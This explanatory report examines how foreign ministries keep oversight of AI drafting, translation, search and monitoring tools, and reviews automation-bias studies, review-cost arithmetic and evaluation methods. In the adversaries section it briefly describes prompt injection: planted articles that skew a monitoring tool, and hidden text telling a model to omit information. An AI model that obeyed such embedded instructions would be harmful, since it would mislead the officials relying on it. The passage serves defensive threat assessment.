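# Human oversight, traceability and exit options for AI tools in government foreign-affairs work

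## What AI tools do foreign ministries use, and what does keeping control of them mean?

A foreign ministry conducts a state's relations with other states, and most of that work is done in writing. Embassies report to the capital in cables, formal messages that the ministry must by law keep as official records and may destroy only under set rules. Officials at home turn the cables into briefs, speaking notes and instructions. The US State Department produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a page from the Technology Modernization Fund, which is a government fund that helped pay for the department's AI.

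Ministries now give their staff AI tools for parts of this work. To keep control of such a tool, a ministry needs four abilities: to understand what the tool did, to challenge it, to replace the tool or its supplier, and to stop using it. (US officials since autumn 2026 often write "Super Intelligence" where they mean AI of any kind; DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, reported that the State Department had extended the term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles.)

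### How a tool arrives at an answer

Most of these tools rest on a large language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and generates the tool's answers. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes in all the text so far, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and picks one, usually from near the top of the list. Then it adds that token to the text and repeats the step. After "The minister expressed", a model might give "concern" 40 per cent, "regret" 15 and "deep" 10. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

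P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A language model calculates how probable a sentence is without checking it against what the minister actually said. Training makes true sentences more probable in many cases, but a fluent false sentence can be just as probable, and engineers call that kind of output a hallucination. Because the model usually chooses words partly at random, the same question can also produce different wording each time it is asked.

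Developers add a search step to tie answers to real documents. The software splits the ministry's documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an official asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the closest passages and gives them to the model with the question. The model therefore receives only a handful of passages from the archive. If the search misses a crucial cable, the answer will leave it out but read just as smoothly.

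The State Department also adds text to each question an official asks its chatbot. In FedScoop's *Mobile app, cable queries among planned expansions of State Department’s AI chatbot* (2025), John Silson, director of analytics at the department's Center for Analytics, described this text as including instructions such as "you are a mid-career professional at the State Department" and a format for the reply. Anyone who later wants to explain an answer therefore needs the question, the added text, the passages from the search and the exact version of the model.

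### Drafting, translation, search and monitoring

The simplest use is drafting, such as turning an officer's meeting notes into a cable in the house format. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *US State Department cable says agency using AI* described State Department staff in June 2025 using StateChat, the department's internal chatbot, to transcribe notes, draft emails and analyse cables.

In FedScoop's *State Department is launching an internal chatbot* (2024), Kelly Fletcher, the department's chief information officer, gave a translation example in which a user loads a 30-page document in Russian and asks for a summary in English. The tool both translates the document and selects what to include, and a reader who doesn't know Russian can't check the translation or the selection.

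Search means using AI to find answers in the ministry's own files. Silson's example questions were when the department last met a certain person and what its officials have said around the world. Before such tools, officials had to ask whoever had served longest on the desk or spend an afternoon in the archive.

In monitoring, the tool scans news or social media in bulk and reports what seems to matter. Fletcher's example was feeding in another country's regional news and getting back an English summary. *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) also lists Northstar, a separate media analytics platform, among the department's AI tools. An official who monitors this way has usually not read the articles the summary leaves out, so cannot easily notice when an important one is missing.

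In practice, these uses overlap. A morning digest of the Arabic press involves all of them except the archive search. Ministries also want agents, which are AI systems that go beyond answering questions and take actions in other systems, such as sending or filing. Defense One's *State Department CIO hopes agentic AI can help employees* (2025) reports that Fletcher wanted a tool that could do more than tell employees how much leave they have.

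### StateChat

StateChat is the best-documented of these tools, largely because the State Department published a playbook about it in July 2026 for other US agencies to follow. Staff began trying out public chatbots in 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026), and the department launched its own chatbot in 2024. MeriTalk reports that the Center for Analytics, in the department's Bureau of Diplomatic Technology, designed, developed and deployed it.

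Although the department built StateChat, in March 2025 the tool ran on software from the data company Palantir and on OpenAI's models in Microsoft's Azure cloud, FedScoop reported. StateChat has run on different models, and the department has since dropped Anthropic's model, Claude, according to a headline on Nextgov/FCW's *State Department* page.

The department approved StateChat for sensitive but unclassified information, which excludes classified cables. StateChat holds a "High" authorisation under the Federal Information Security Management Act, the strictest of three levels. According to Smith, the authorisation took a year to obtain.

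StateChat gained access to internal files in stages. An early prototype had no connection to department systems and deleted each conversation after 24 hours. That detail comes from a version of the State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) that ChatGPT compiled for a public collection of strategic plans, so it deserves some caution. According to the same version, the High authorisation gave the tool access to cables, internal reports and files on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. This is consistent with press reports that Silson's colleagues were still working on loading cables in March 2025 and that staff were using the tool to analyse them by June. StateChat also answers questions from the Foreign Affairs Manual, the department's rulebook. Smith notes that this function used to have a separate tab but now runs in the background. That is convenient,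 but users no longer choose which collection of documents an answer should come from.

As of June 2026, StateChat had over 62,000 users, or about 78% of a workforce that the Technology Modernization Fund puts at 80,000. Adoption extended across 98% of US diplomatic posts, but an embassy of 300 people with a few users presumably counts the same as one where everybody uses the tool. The user total also doesn't show how often people use it. In March 2025 Silson counted about 10,000 users in an average week, and some three months later the department gave its total as about 40,000, so many of them probably used it only occasionally.

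Department staff also have a general-purpose assistant besides StateChat. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) recommended Google's Gemini, which staff can use inside the department's Google workspace. A rule that applies only to StateChat would not cover their use of Gemini.

### What other ministries have built

France chose a narrower tool, DiploIA, which its foreign ministry has used since May 2025 to translate and transcribe in roughly 100 languages. It can process an hour of recorded speech in a couple of minutes, according to Slator's *French Government Quietly Deploys a Language AI Tool for 13K Diplomats*, which relies on the French news site Acteurs Publics. The ministry's digital director, Virginie Rozière, explained that DiploIA has no chatbot because staff had not expressed a need for one. The ministry runs everything in two data centres of its own, so that "no content transits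 through external platforms". Rozière says that a ministry that controls its tools also controls risks such as data leaks, hallucinations and bias. That is plausible for leaks, but running a tool on the ministry's own servers does not prevent mistranslations.

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is introducing AI for a wide range of work. It reported in *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Holds Kick-off Meeting for Phase 2* (2026) that pilot services from a three-year project had started at the beginning of the year. The second phase adds agents, extends the system to missions in Asia and aims at "supporting strategic decision-making", which goes well beyond translating letters. The ministry will also test a Korean model on a Korean-made chip, which would reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers if it works.

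Germany's Federal Foreign Office has a Data Innovation Lab that develops prototypes with diplomats. In Digital Watch's *Networking Session #26 Transforming Diplomacy for a Shared Tomorrow* (2025), Claire Patzig, a computer scientist at the lab, described a negotiation tool for the UN climate conferences. The lab hopes to publish the code so that smaller states can use it too. Blaser's *Beyond Borders* describes Croatia's Bilateral Navigator, which combines dozens of datasets into profiles of how any two of 193 countries relate. A small ministry that uses it gets a lot of analysis from one system and has to take much of it on trust.

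Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) has published rules for its use of AI but few details. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* of December 2025 lists broad categories such as "workplace productivity" and "image processing". The department assigns every use an accountable owner and promises always to keep a human in the loop, but the statement names no tools, so an outsider cannot tell which systems the promise covers. An earlier version mentioned a government-wide trial of Copilot, Microsoft's assistant.

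ANU Cybernetics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* page, which tracks revisions, shows that in June 2026 DFAT announced a Chief AI Officer and cut a phrase about training from its statement. Staff previously had to complete training "before they are granted access". Now staff who use AI must complete it, but the statement doesn't specify when. The change may be only editorial or it may loosen the rule, and the statement doesn't make clear which.

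### Tools that no ministry approved

Some diplomats use AI tools that their ministries never approved. They draft, translate and summarise with ChatGPT or the Chinese service DeepSeek, often through personal accounts. Jovan Kurbalija, who heads DiploFoundation, an organisation that trains diplomats, calls this "Shadow AI". Digital Watch's *When AI use turns dangerous for diplomats* sets out his argument that months of such prompts together reveal a country's positions. A request for talking points shows what a government cares about, and a request for a negotiating strategy shows where it might compromise. The prompts are stored on servers that a foreign court may be able to reach.

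In that account, Kurbalija gives no figure for how common the habit is, and people who break rules seldom report it. But the habit is not always secret. A columnist in the Inquirer's *Leveraging AI for diplomacy* recalled a workshop where an embassy brought in experts to teach its staff to use ChatGPT for memos, reports and speeches. The experts warned them to verify the output and to keep confidential information out of ChatGPT.

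Kurbalija thinks that bans and awareness campaigns rarely change behaviour, so ministries should offer a safe alternative of comparable quality. Kurbalija also thinks that open-source models make this affordable. Most of these models are more exactly called open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the trained parameters, so a government can run the model on its own computers. Fletcher reasoned similarly in 2024, when staff were asking for a chatbot and Fletcher did not want State Department data "leaving the State Department environment". Virginia Blaser, a retired US diplomat, argues that Washington too often uses security as a blanket excuse to avoid open-source and foreign-made tools.

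The supply argument seems right, since a diplomat with a deadline will use whatever works. But the adoption figures for StateChat cannot show whether shadow use fell, because they only count people who use the approved tool, and some of those people may also use ChatGPT on their phones.

### One cable, four ways to lose control

Suppose a political officer at an embassy meets a deputy trade minister, who remarks that the government "could look at" lifting a tariff. The officer gives the meeting notes to an AI tool. The tool drafts a cable in which the government is "prepared to" lift the tariff, and adds that the deputy minister made a similar offer two years ago. A superior clears the text and the embassy sends it.

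The new sentence may have come from an old cable that the search turned up, or the model may have made the offer up. To find out, the ministry needs traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards which system, model version, sources and people produced a text or judgement. Traceability depends on logs, the time-stamped entries that a system makes automatically of what it received, did and returned, and on provenance, information on where a text, image or claim came from and how it changed on the way. If the tool kept none of this, the ministry has lost the ability to understand how the sentence was produced, and it can't learn how many other cables contain one like it. Its other forms of control may remain. The superior can still strike the sentence, the ministry can still change supplier, and the officer can still write the next cable by hand.

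Human oversight means that a named official can check, correct, overrule or halt what an AI tool does, and has the time and information to do so. If the superior has forty drafts to clear before lunch, he or she has the authority to challenge "prepared to" but not the time, so the phrase goes through even if the tool's logs show exactly how it got there. Even an unhurried reader has to contend with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. The State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people on AI, but according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a sponsored webcast summary, employees still need to understand when to question its answers.

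Replacement can fail even when the logs are complete and the superior catches both errors. The hidden instructions, cable templates and search index may exist only in one supplier's format. If that supplier raises its price or withdraws the model, the ministry can go back to typing but cannot move to a competitor. This is lock-in, a dependence on one supplier that makes leaving slow, costly or impossible. A model gateway, a software layer between a tool and its models, eases lock-in by letting the ministry exchange one model for another. The ministry then has to know whether the new model preserves wording such as "could look at". For that it needs a regression test, a fixed set of tasks that staff run again after every change to see what has become worse.

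A ministry can manage all of this, with three suppliers on call, and still be unable to stop using an AI tool because its staff can't do the work without it. For example, an embassy might have given up a junior post when drafting got faster, leaving officers who have never written a cable from raw notes. A Business Standard column from June 2026 raised this worry about a "second brain" tool associated with Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan. The tool could take over drafting briefs and compiling country reports, tasks that junior diplomats have traditionally done and presumably learn the trade from. Without diplomats who have done this work, nobody can carry out the ministry's planned fallback, the manual or simpler way of doing the work when the tool is unavailable.

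Incentives can have the same effect. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) recommends that promotion in the State Department depend partly on the successful use of AI. This would give officers a reason not to report a tool that doesn't work. A stop rule is a condition, set in advance, under which the ministry suspends or ends its use of a tool. With such a rule, stopping a failing tool depends less on an individual officer speaking up.

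A ministry has an exit option if it has a practical, tested way to replace or stop using a tool without losing the work that depends on it. A termination clause in a contract is not enough by itself.

### Why foreign affairs is a hard setting

Plenty of offices use AI to draft and summarise. Three features of diplomacy make mistakes there harder to catch and more expensive.

Secrecy means fewer people can notice an error. The deputy trade minister would spot the error in "prepared to" at once, but the embassy would not show the minister the cable. Outside researchers cannot sample the output either. Secrecy can also make answers incomplete. StateChat holds nothing classified, so its answer about what the department knows of an official leaves out anything in the classified files, which may be the information that matters.

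Exact wording also matters. Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967 called for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text has "des territoires occupés", which readers can take to mean all of them, and governments and lawyers have argued over the difference ever since. A human or machine translator could produce either version, and it would be fluent and defensible. Models tend to produce the likely phrase, while diplomats often choose an unlikely one on purpose because the usual one would commit their government to something.

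Foreign ministries also face well-funded, patient adversaries. CBS News reported on a State Department cable about a campaign that began in April 2025, in which a hacker posed as a department official to get into the Gmail accounts of scholars, dissidents, journalists and former department staff. Industry partners attributed it to an actor associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service. An adversary willing to put that much effort into individual email accounts has every reason to target a tool that a whole ministry relies on, and may not need to break in. A monitoring tool takes in whatever a foreign government publishes, so a flood of planted articles can skew its summary. A document can also carry hidden text telling the model to leave something out. The model receives its instructions and source material as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably tell them apart. If the tool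 only answers questions, a distorted summary still has to go through an official before it affects anything outside the ministry. An agent with permission to send messages removes that step unless the ministry deliberately adds it back.

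## Do officials catch the errors in AI drafts, translations and search results?

For most ministries, the official who checks the AI's output is the main safeguard. Foreign ministries can easily promise to keep a human in the loop, as Australia's DFAT does, because a superior already has to clear a text before it leaves the ministry. This protection depends on how often the superior notices mistakes. Most measurements of how often people do so come from cadets, doctors and paid volunteers, so they give only a rough idea of how diplomats would do.

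### Approval, monitoring and review afterwards

Approval before use means that an official must accept each item before it goes out, as in cable clearance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the strongest and slowest kind of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

Under monitoring, the tool runs by itself while an official watches and can step in. An example is a press digest that goes out at six every morning unless a duty officer holds it back. The officer may expect the tool to flag unusual cases. According to Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) considers that expectation a myth because most systems judge their own limits badly.

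In review afterwards, officials examine output that has already gone out, usually a sample of it. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), EU law relies on this for online platforms, where software can make the first decision about a post and qualified staff look at the case later. Users whose posts are removed have a reason to complain, so they find many of the errors for the platform. A foreign ministry gets no such complaints about its cables, so it has to look for the errors itself. Somebody may have acted on a cable before the ministry finds an error in it, but the ministry can still correct the record.

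*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining the arrangements according to the stakes. For example, a ministry might require approval for any text that states a government's position, have a duty officer monitor routine digests, and check a sample of both afterwards.

### What people do when the machine is wrong

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People follow wrong advice (commission), or they miss a problem because the system did not flag it (omission). Most experiments measure only errors of commission.

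Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most, so a little knowledge of AI seems to make people more likely to trust it. These rates include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how often people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

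In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. The advice was correct in about half of all trials in these rounds. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the cadets' better scores in practice rounds, so military training may help.

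Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That would make excessive distrust the bigger problem, but the figure probably overstates it. The trial counts suggest that the figure includes trials where the participant was right from the start and had nothing to change.

Some of the medical results are much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, pathologists made their own assessment before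 they saw the AI's, and the researchers found automation bias in only about 7% of cases. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first view, even when the AI was correct.

Training does not stop people from missing AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations; about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The fact that the State Department has trained 55,000 employees therefore does not show how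 many errors its staff will catch.

However, in a trial in real clinics, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not tell the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale. It is weaker evidence on whether they would have spotted a wrong assessment, because the researchers compared notes and did not plant errors.

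The experiment closest to an official's desk comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge short answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about science, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each participant had one kind of help:

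| Help available | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 72% |
| Three most relevant paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 65% |
| Another AI's explanation | 25 | 81% | 87% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, which sounds like good news for the AI explanations. But people who read them accepted 87% of the answers when only about 70% were right. The averages imply that they caught roughly 40% of the wrong answers, against about 75% for readers of the full article and 80% for readers of the paragraphs. Overall accuracy hides this because most answers were correct. Someone who approves everything from a tool with a 5% error rate is right 95% of the time. (The researchers had instructed the explaining model to justify each answer, so a more neutral checker might do less harm.)

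In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. A bonus for the best performers had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. When reviewers had to supply the correct figure themselves, they flagged fewer mistakes but also raised fewer false alarms. Officials who have to rewrite every sentence they object to face the same small disincentive to flag errors each time.

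Reviewers may be less careful with better tools. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools of varying accuracy. This seems natural, since an official who has found nothing wrong in 200 drafts will probably read the next one quickly.

### Does the human reviewer make a bad tool look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight. Some restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Others stress that officials may overrule the machine, but Green presents evidence that they do this badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.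 US judges often ignored algorithms' recommendations to release defendants. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, cites a study which found that following the algorithm would have put considerably fewer people in jail without reducing public safety.

Seven of the documents call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely. Green doubts that the usual measures for achieving it work. For example, explanations can increase trust in wrong output, and automation bias persists after training.

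Green's second argument is that if people can't do the checking a policy assigns to them, the policy creates a false sense of security and makes a flawed tool easier to adopt. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the output is blamed, while those who chose the tool are not. In the earlier example, the superior who cleared "prepared to" would have to answer for the cable, although somebody else decided to give embassies a tool that strengthens verbs.

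Green would therefore require agencies to justify a tool in writing before they adopt it, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification for public review and approval. A foreign ministry could hardly publish all the details of a tool that processes its cables, but a parliamentary committee or an audit office with security clearance could review them.

Defenders of oversight reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, argues that a human overseer can also bring empathy to a decision and provides accountability, because an AI system cannot be liable for anything. Somebody does have to sign a diplomatic note, but this reply does not answer Green's complaint, since the person who signs may have had no real chance of finding the mistake.

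Other researchers accept much of the criticism and try to specify what would work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts oversight as effective only if it makes harm rarer or less severe, including harm from the human intervention itself. The work can be spread over several people and levels of an organisation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A cable's reviewer would need to be able to stop it, see the sources, be alert enough to use them, and have no reason to approve it without checking.

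Green's evidence also comes largely from predictions and identifications, which are hard to check at the time. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend, but an official can often check whether a cable says what the draft claims. Human review may therefore work better for text than for risk scores, if the official has the documents and the time to read them.

### Which errors are visible in the draft?

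Most serious errors leave no reliable trace in the text that the reviewer receives.

If an AI-drafted brief on fishing rights cites a cable as "23 Lisbon 1147", an invented reference would look exactly like a real one. Ordinary software can check whether the cable exists in seconds, before anyone sees the draft. If the cable exists but doesn't support the sentence, the error is harder to catch because someone has to read the cable. Beck and colleagues planted a similar error, a figure that was in the table but belonged to a different year or category. Reviewers who had the table in front of them caught it in about 77% of cases. They caught 82% of wrong digits, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. An official who doesn't know the background of a negotiation may likewise miss errors even with the right document open.

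A lost caveat is harder to notice. Suppose an embassy reports that two contacts, neither of them close to the president, expect a spring election, and the summary reads "Contacts expect a spring election." The summary is clearer and more confident than the report, and nothing in it looks wrong. To find the missing words, the reviewer has to read the original report, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns of a similar problem, in which a model is not cautious enough about a causal claim and automation bias amplifies the error. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people with the full article did significantly better on lists and summaries than people with an AI explanation, although the type of help made no difference to accuracy on simple facts.

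A mistranslation can change a commitment and still read fluently. The French verb *demander* means "to ask", so a draft in which Paris "demands" an explanation makes the relationship sound colder than it is. A reviewer who reads French can catch this by checking the original. If the reviewer doesn't read French, the best chance of catching it is that an officer who was at the meeting remembers the friendly tone.

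The hardest error to find is a relevant document missing from the search results. Suppose an official asks about a border dispute and the tool finds four cables but misses a fifth, which reports that the neighbouring government has withdrawn its offer. The answer cites all four correctly, so a reviewer who opens them will become more confident in the wrong conclusion. The experiment with the cadets could not measure such errors of omission. To find the fifth cable, somebody has to search again in different words or ask a colleague who remembers it.

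### A thousand drafts

Suppose a ministry produces 1,000 drafts with an AI tool, 5% of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. The number of flawed drafts that go out is:

1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 20

The reviewers stop 30 of the 50 flawed drafts. This 60% catch rate is an assumption, but it is within the range Beck and colleagues measured for different types of error.

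A second reader who misses errors independently of the first would catch 60% of the remaining 20, leaving 8 in the final document. But suppose the first reader caught the 30 errors that anyone familiar with the file could see, and the other 20 are lost caveats and missing cables. A second reader who gets only the draft will catch none of those 20. Most real pairs of readers will miss between 8 and 20 errors.

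A better model may help less than its error rate suggests, because reviewers may check its drafts less carefully. If a new version halves the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, 25 of every 1,000 drafts are flawed. If reviewers then catch only 20% of those, 20 still go out.

Review also takes time. Suppose an officer needs 60 minutes to write such a draft by hand and 15 minutes with the tool, saving 45 minutes. Suppose also that reading the draft without checking it takes five minutes, that the draft makes 20 factual claims, and that officials check each claim at the speed of the volunteers in Irons and colleagues' study.

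| Review of each draft | Minutes of review | Minutes still saved | Hours saved over 1,000 drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the draft only | 5 | 40 | 670 |
| Check 20 claims against retrieved paragraphs | 11 | 34 | 570 |
| Check 20 claims against the full source | 15 | 30 | 500 |
| Two people check against the full source | 31 | 14 | 240 |

If a draft contains about 59 claims, checking them once against the full source takes as much time as using AI saved. Checking could easily take longer in practice, because the volunteers judged short answers about short articles, while a brief may rest on ten long cables. But drafts that officers write themselves also need clearance, so some of the review time would be needed without AI.

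An officer who drafts a text without AI has to read the sources. When AI writes the draft, the reviewer has to do that reading. If the reviewer skips it, nobody in the ministry has read the documents the text relies on. A ministry that reports the hours its tool has saved should therefore subtract the time officials spend checking the output, and say how they checked it.

### Ways to improve the review

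The best-supported change is to show reviewers the sources. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) includes rigour among its principles for policymaking, and treats a model's output as unverified until somebody has checked it against original sources. Irons and colleagues' results suggest that the tool can show the relevant paragraph beside a name, date or figure, but that reviewers checking a summary should have the whole document. An AI-written explanation of why the draft is right seems a poor substitute for either. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise.

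This still doesn't reveal the cable the search missed, because the paragraphs come from the same search. For an important brief, somebody should run a separate search before looking at the tool's results.

Reviewers can also write down their own view before they open the draft. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. In the experiments above, the cadets and pathologists answered first and followed wrong advice fairly rarely, while the radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image and did much worse. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive. Another reason to write first comes from a study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which writing with a chatbot shifted people's opinions towards the ones the model suggested.

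For a cable, the officer could write two or three lines recording what the minister offered, on what conditions, and in which words. This takes a few minutes and requires an officer who could have written the cable. Fourie and colleagues want policymakers to keep the capacity to work without the model, and a US diplomat in The Foreign Service Journal warns that over-reliance can dull analytical instincts. But the pathologists show that people who answer first may then defend their own mistakes. If the officer's summary and the draft disagree, the officer should check the meeting notes or the recording before choosing between them.

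A second reader makes sense for text that binds the government, such as a treaty clause or a formal note. EDPS (2026) calls for stricter and more formal oversight where the risk is high and accepts lighter checks elsewhere. Beck and colleagues caution that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality if the same AI suggestion has influenced all of them. The second reader should therefore start with the source. For a translation, a linguist could translate the decisive sentences before seeing the machine's version. Second reading of this kind has less direct evidence behind it than checking against sources, and the arithmetic above shows how much its value depends on the readers' independence.

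Finally, a ministry can plant errors to see what its own reviewers catch. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used planted errors to test models as reviewers, and several of its error types would suit a ministry's test. In one, "performs comparably to prior methods" became "consistently surpasses all prior methods", which is the same kind of change as turning "could look at" into "prepared to".

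The ministry would put drafts with known errors into the normal clearance queue, block them from being sent out, and count how many the reviewers stop. It needs a fair number of drafts to get a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. The ministry should also count each type of error separately, since reviewers who catch every wrong date may miss most omitted caveats. This test measures only the reviewers, so the ministry still has to test the model separately.

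Planted errors may not make reviewers more vigilant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known-wrong cases in training, but Beck and colleagues found that people who began with three wrong suggestions did no better afterwards than people who began with three correct ones. If the measured catch rate is low, telling reviewers to pay more attention will probably not raise it much. The ministry would do better to give them fewer drafts and the original documents, or to stop using the tool for texts where missed errors would do too much harm.

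## How can a ministry test a tool when the right answer is disputed?

Planted errors only work as a test where the ministry knows the right answer, and many questions officials ask an AI tool don't have one. Two experienced ambassadors may disagree about how to respond to a border closure, so nobody can mark a model's proposal right or wrong as they would a date.

### Why ordinary benchmarks fit badly

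Developers usually compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that foreign policy is hard to evaluate this way because of difficulties with representation, inference and specification.

Representation means turning a foreign-policy problem into a test item. The board game *Diplomacy* has a fixed map and fixed moves, but the parties to a real negotiation can add an issue, bring in another state or dissolve the institution that enforces the rules. A multiple-choice question reduces these possibilities to a few options.

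Inference means working out what is true from unreliable information. Governments hide what they want and sometimes lie about it, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. If a ministry sends a sharp note and its neighbour backs down, the neighbour may have been about to back down anyway. The outcome therefore doesn't prove that a model was wrong to recommend a milder note.

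Specification means deciding what counts as success. A government may want security, trade, legitimacy and re-election at once, and its officials will disagree about how to weigh them. Anyone who writes a rule for scoring ceasefire proposals is therefore making a political choice.

Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, mostly titles and abstracts, to find out how much public research directly evaluates AI for statecraft. They searched for relevant terms, then classified the 1,370 strongest candidates with help from AI models. They found only 12 such papers, about 0.015% of the records. Five concern real statecraft, including wargames, escalation and territorial disputes, but none of these five covers drafting a cable or checking a treaty text. The other seven use proxies, mainly *Diplomacy* and *Civilization*-style games.

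The true number is probably somewhat higher than 12, because the count leaves out the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, which Pozniak and Sania cite elsewhere in the same paper. Their most important caveat is that governments and suppliers may run classified tests that outsiders can't see. The screen is good evidence that outside researchers have little to inspect, but it doesn't show how much testing ministries do.

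### A task card for a draft agreement

Pozniak and Sania propose testing models on small pieces of work that officials already do, instead of asking whether a model is good at foreign policy. For each piece of work, researchers would write a task card that describes the task, the official's role and the scoring. The card separates what testers can score directly, what experts must judge and what the test leaves unresolved.

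One of their examples is the review of draft language, in which the tool flags clauses, caveats and obligations. They give only an outline, but a full card for a draft fisheries agreement might look like this:

| Part of the card | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Input | The draft in both languages, the text from the previous round, and the agreements it cites. Testers have changed one "shall" to "should" and made one deadline conflict with an annex. |
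| Output | A list of who must do what by when, with article numbers; changes since the previous round; clauses that need a lawyer's attention. |
| Human role | A treaty lawyer checks the list against the text, decides what to raise with the other side, and signs the advice. The tool does not rewrite clauses. |
| Scored directly | Obligations found, obligations invented, correct article numbers, planted changes found. |
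| Judged by experts | Whether the tool flagged the ambiguities that matter and described them fairly. Two lawyers grade separately. |
| Left unresolved | Whether the other side will comply, and whether the government should sign. |

Suppose the draft contains 40 obligations and the tool lists 42, of which 36 are real. The tool has found 90% of the obligations (36 of 40), and 86% of its list is correct (36 of 42). The ministry should also check which four it missed, since one missed duty to admit foreign inspectors may matter more than three missed reporting dates.

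The card needs the experts' part because negotiators sometimes leave a clause ambiguous on purpose, as with the withdrawal clause in Resolution 242. A tool can help by flagging such a clause, but "correcting" it could undo the compromise.

Pozniak and Sania also want testers to compare the model alone, the official alone and the two together. A score of 90% means little until the ministry knows how many obligations its lawyers find without help. The card covers only one task. In *POLIS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of government policy work, models were worse at judging whether something complied with a policy than at finding and interpreting the relevant clause. A tool may list a fishing quota correctly but be wrong about whether a fleet has exceeded it.

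### Do models lean towards escalation or towards particular countries?

Researchers can measure a model's leanings without first deciding which answer is right. They ask the same question many times, change one detail, and see how the answers shift.

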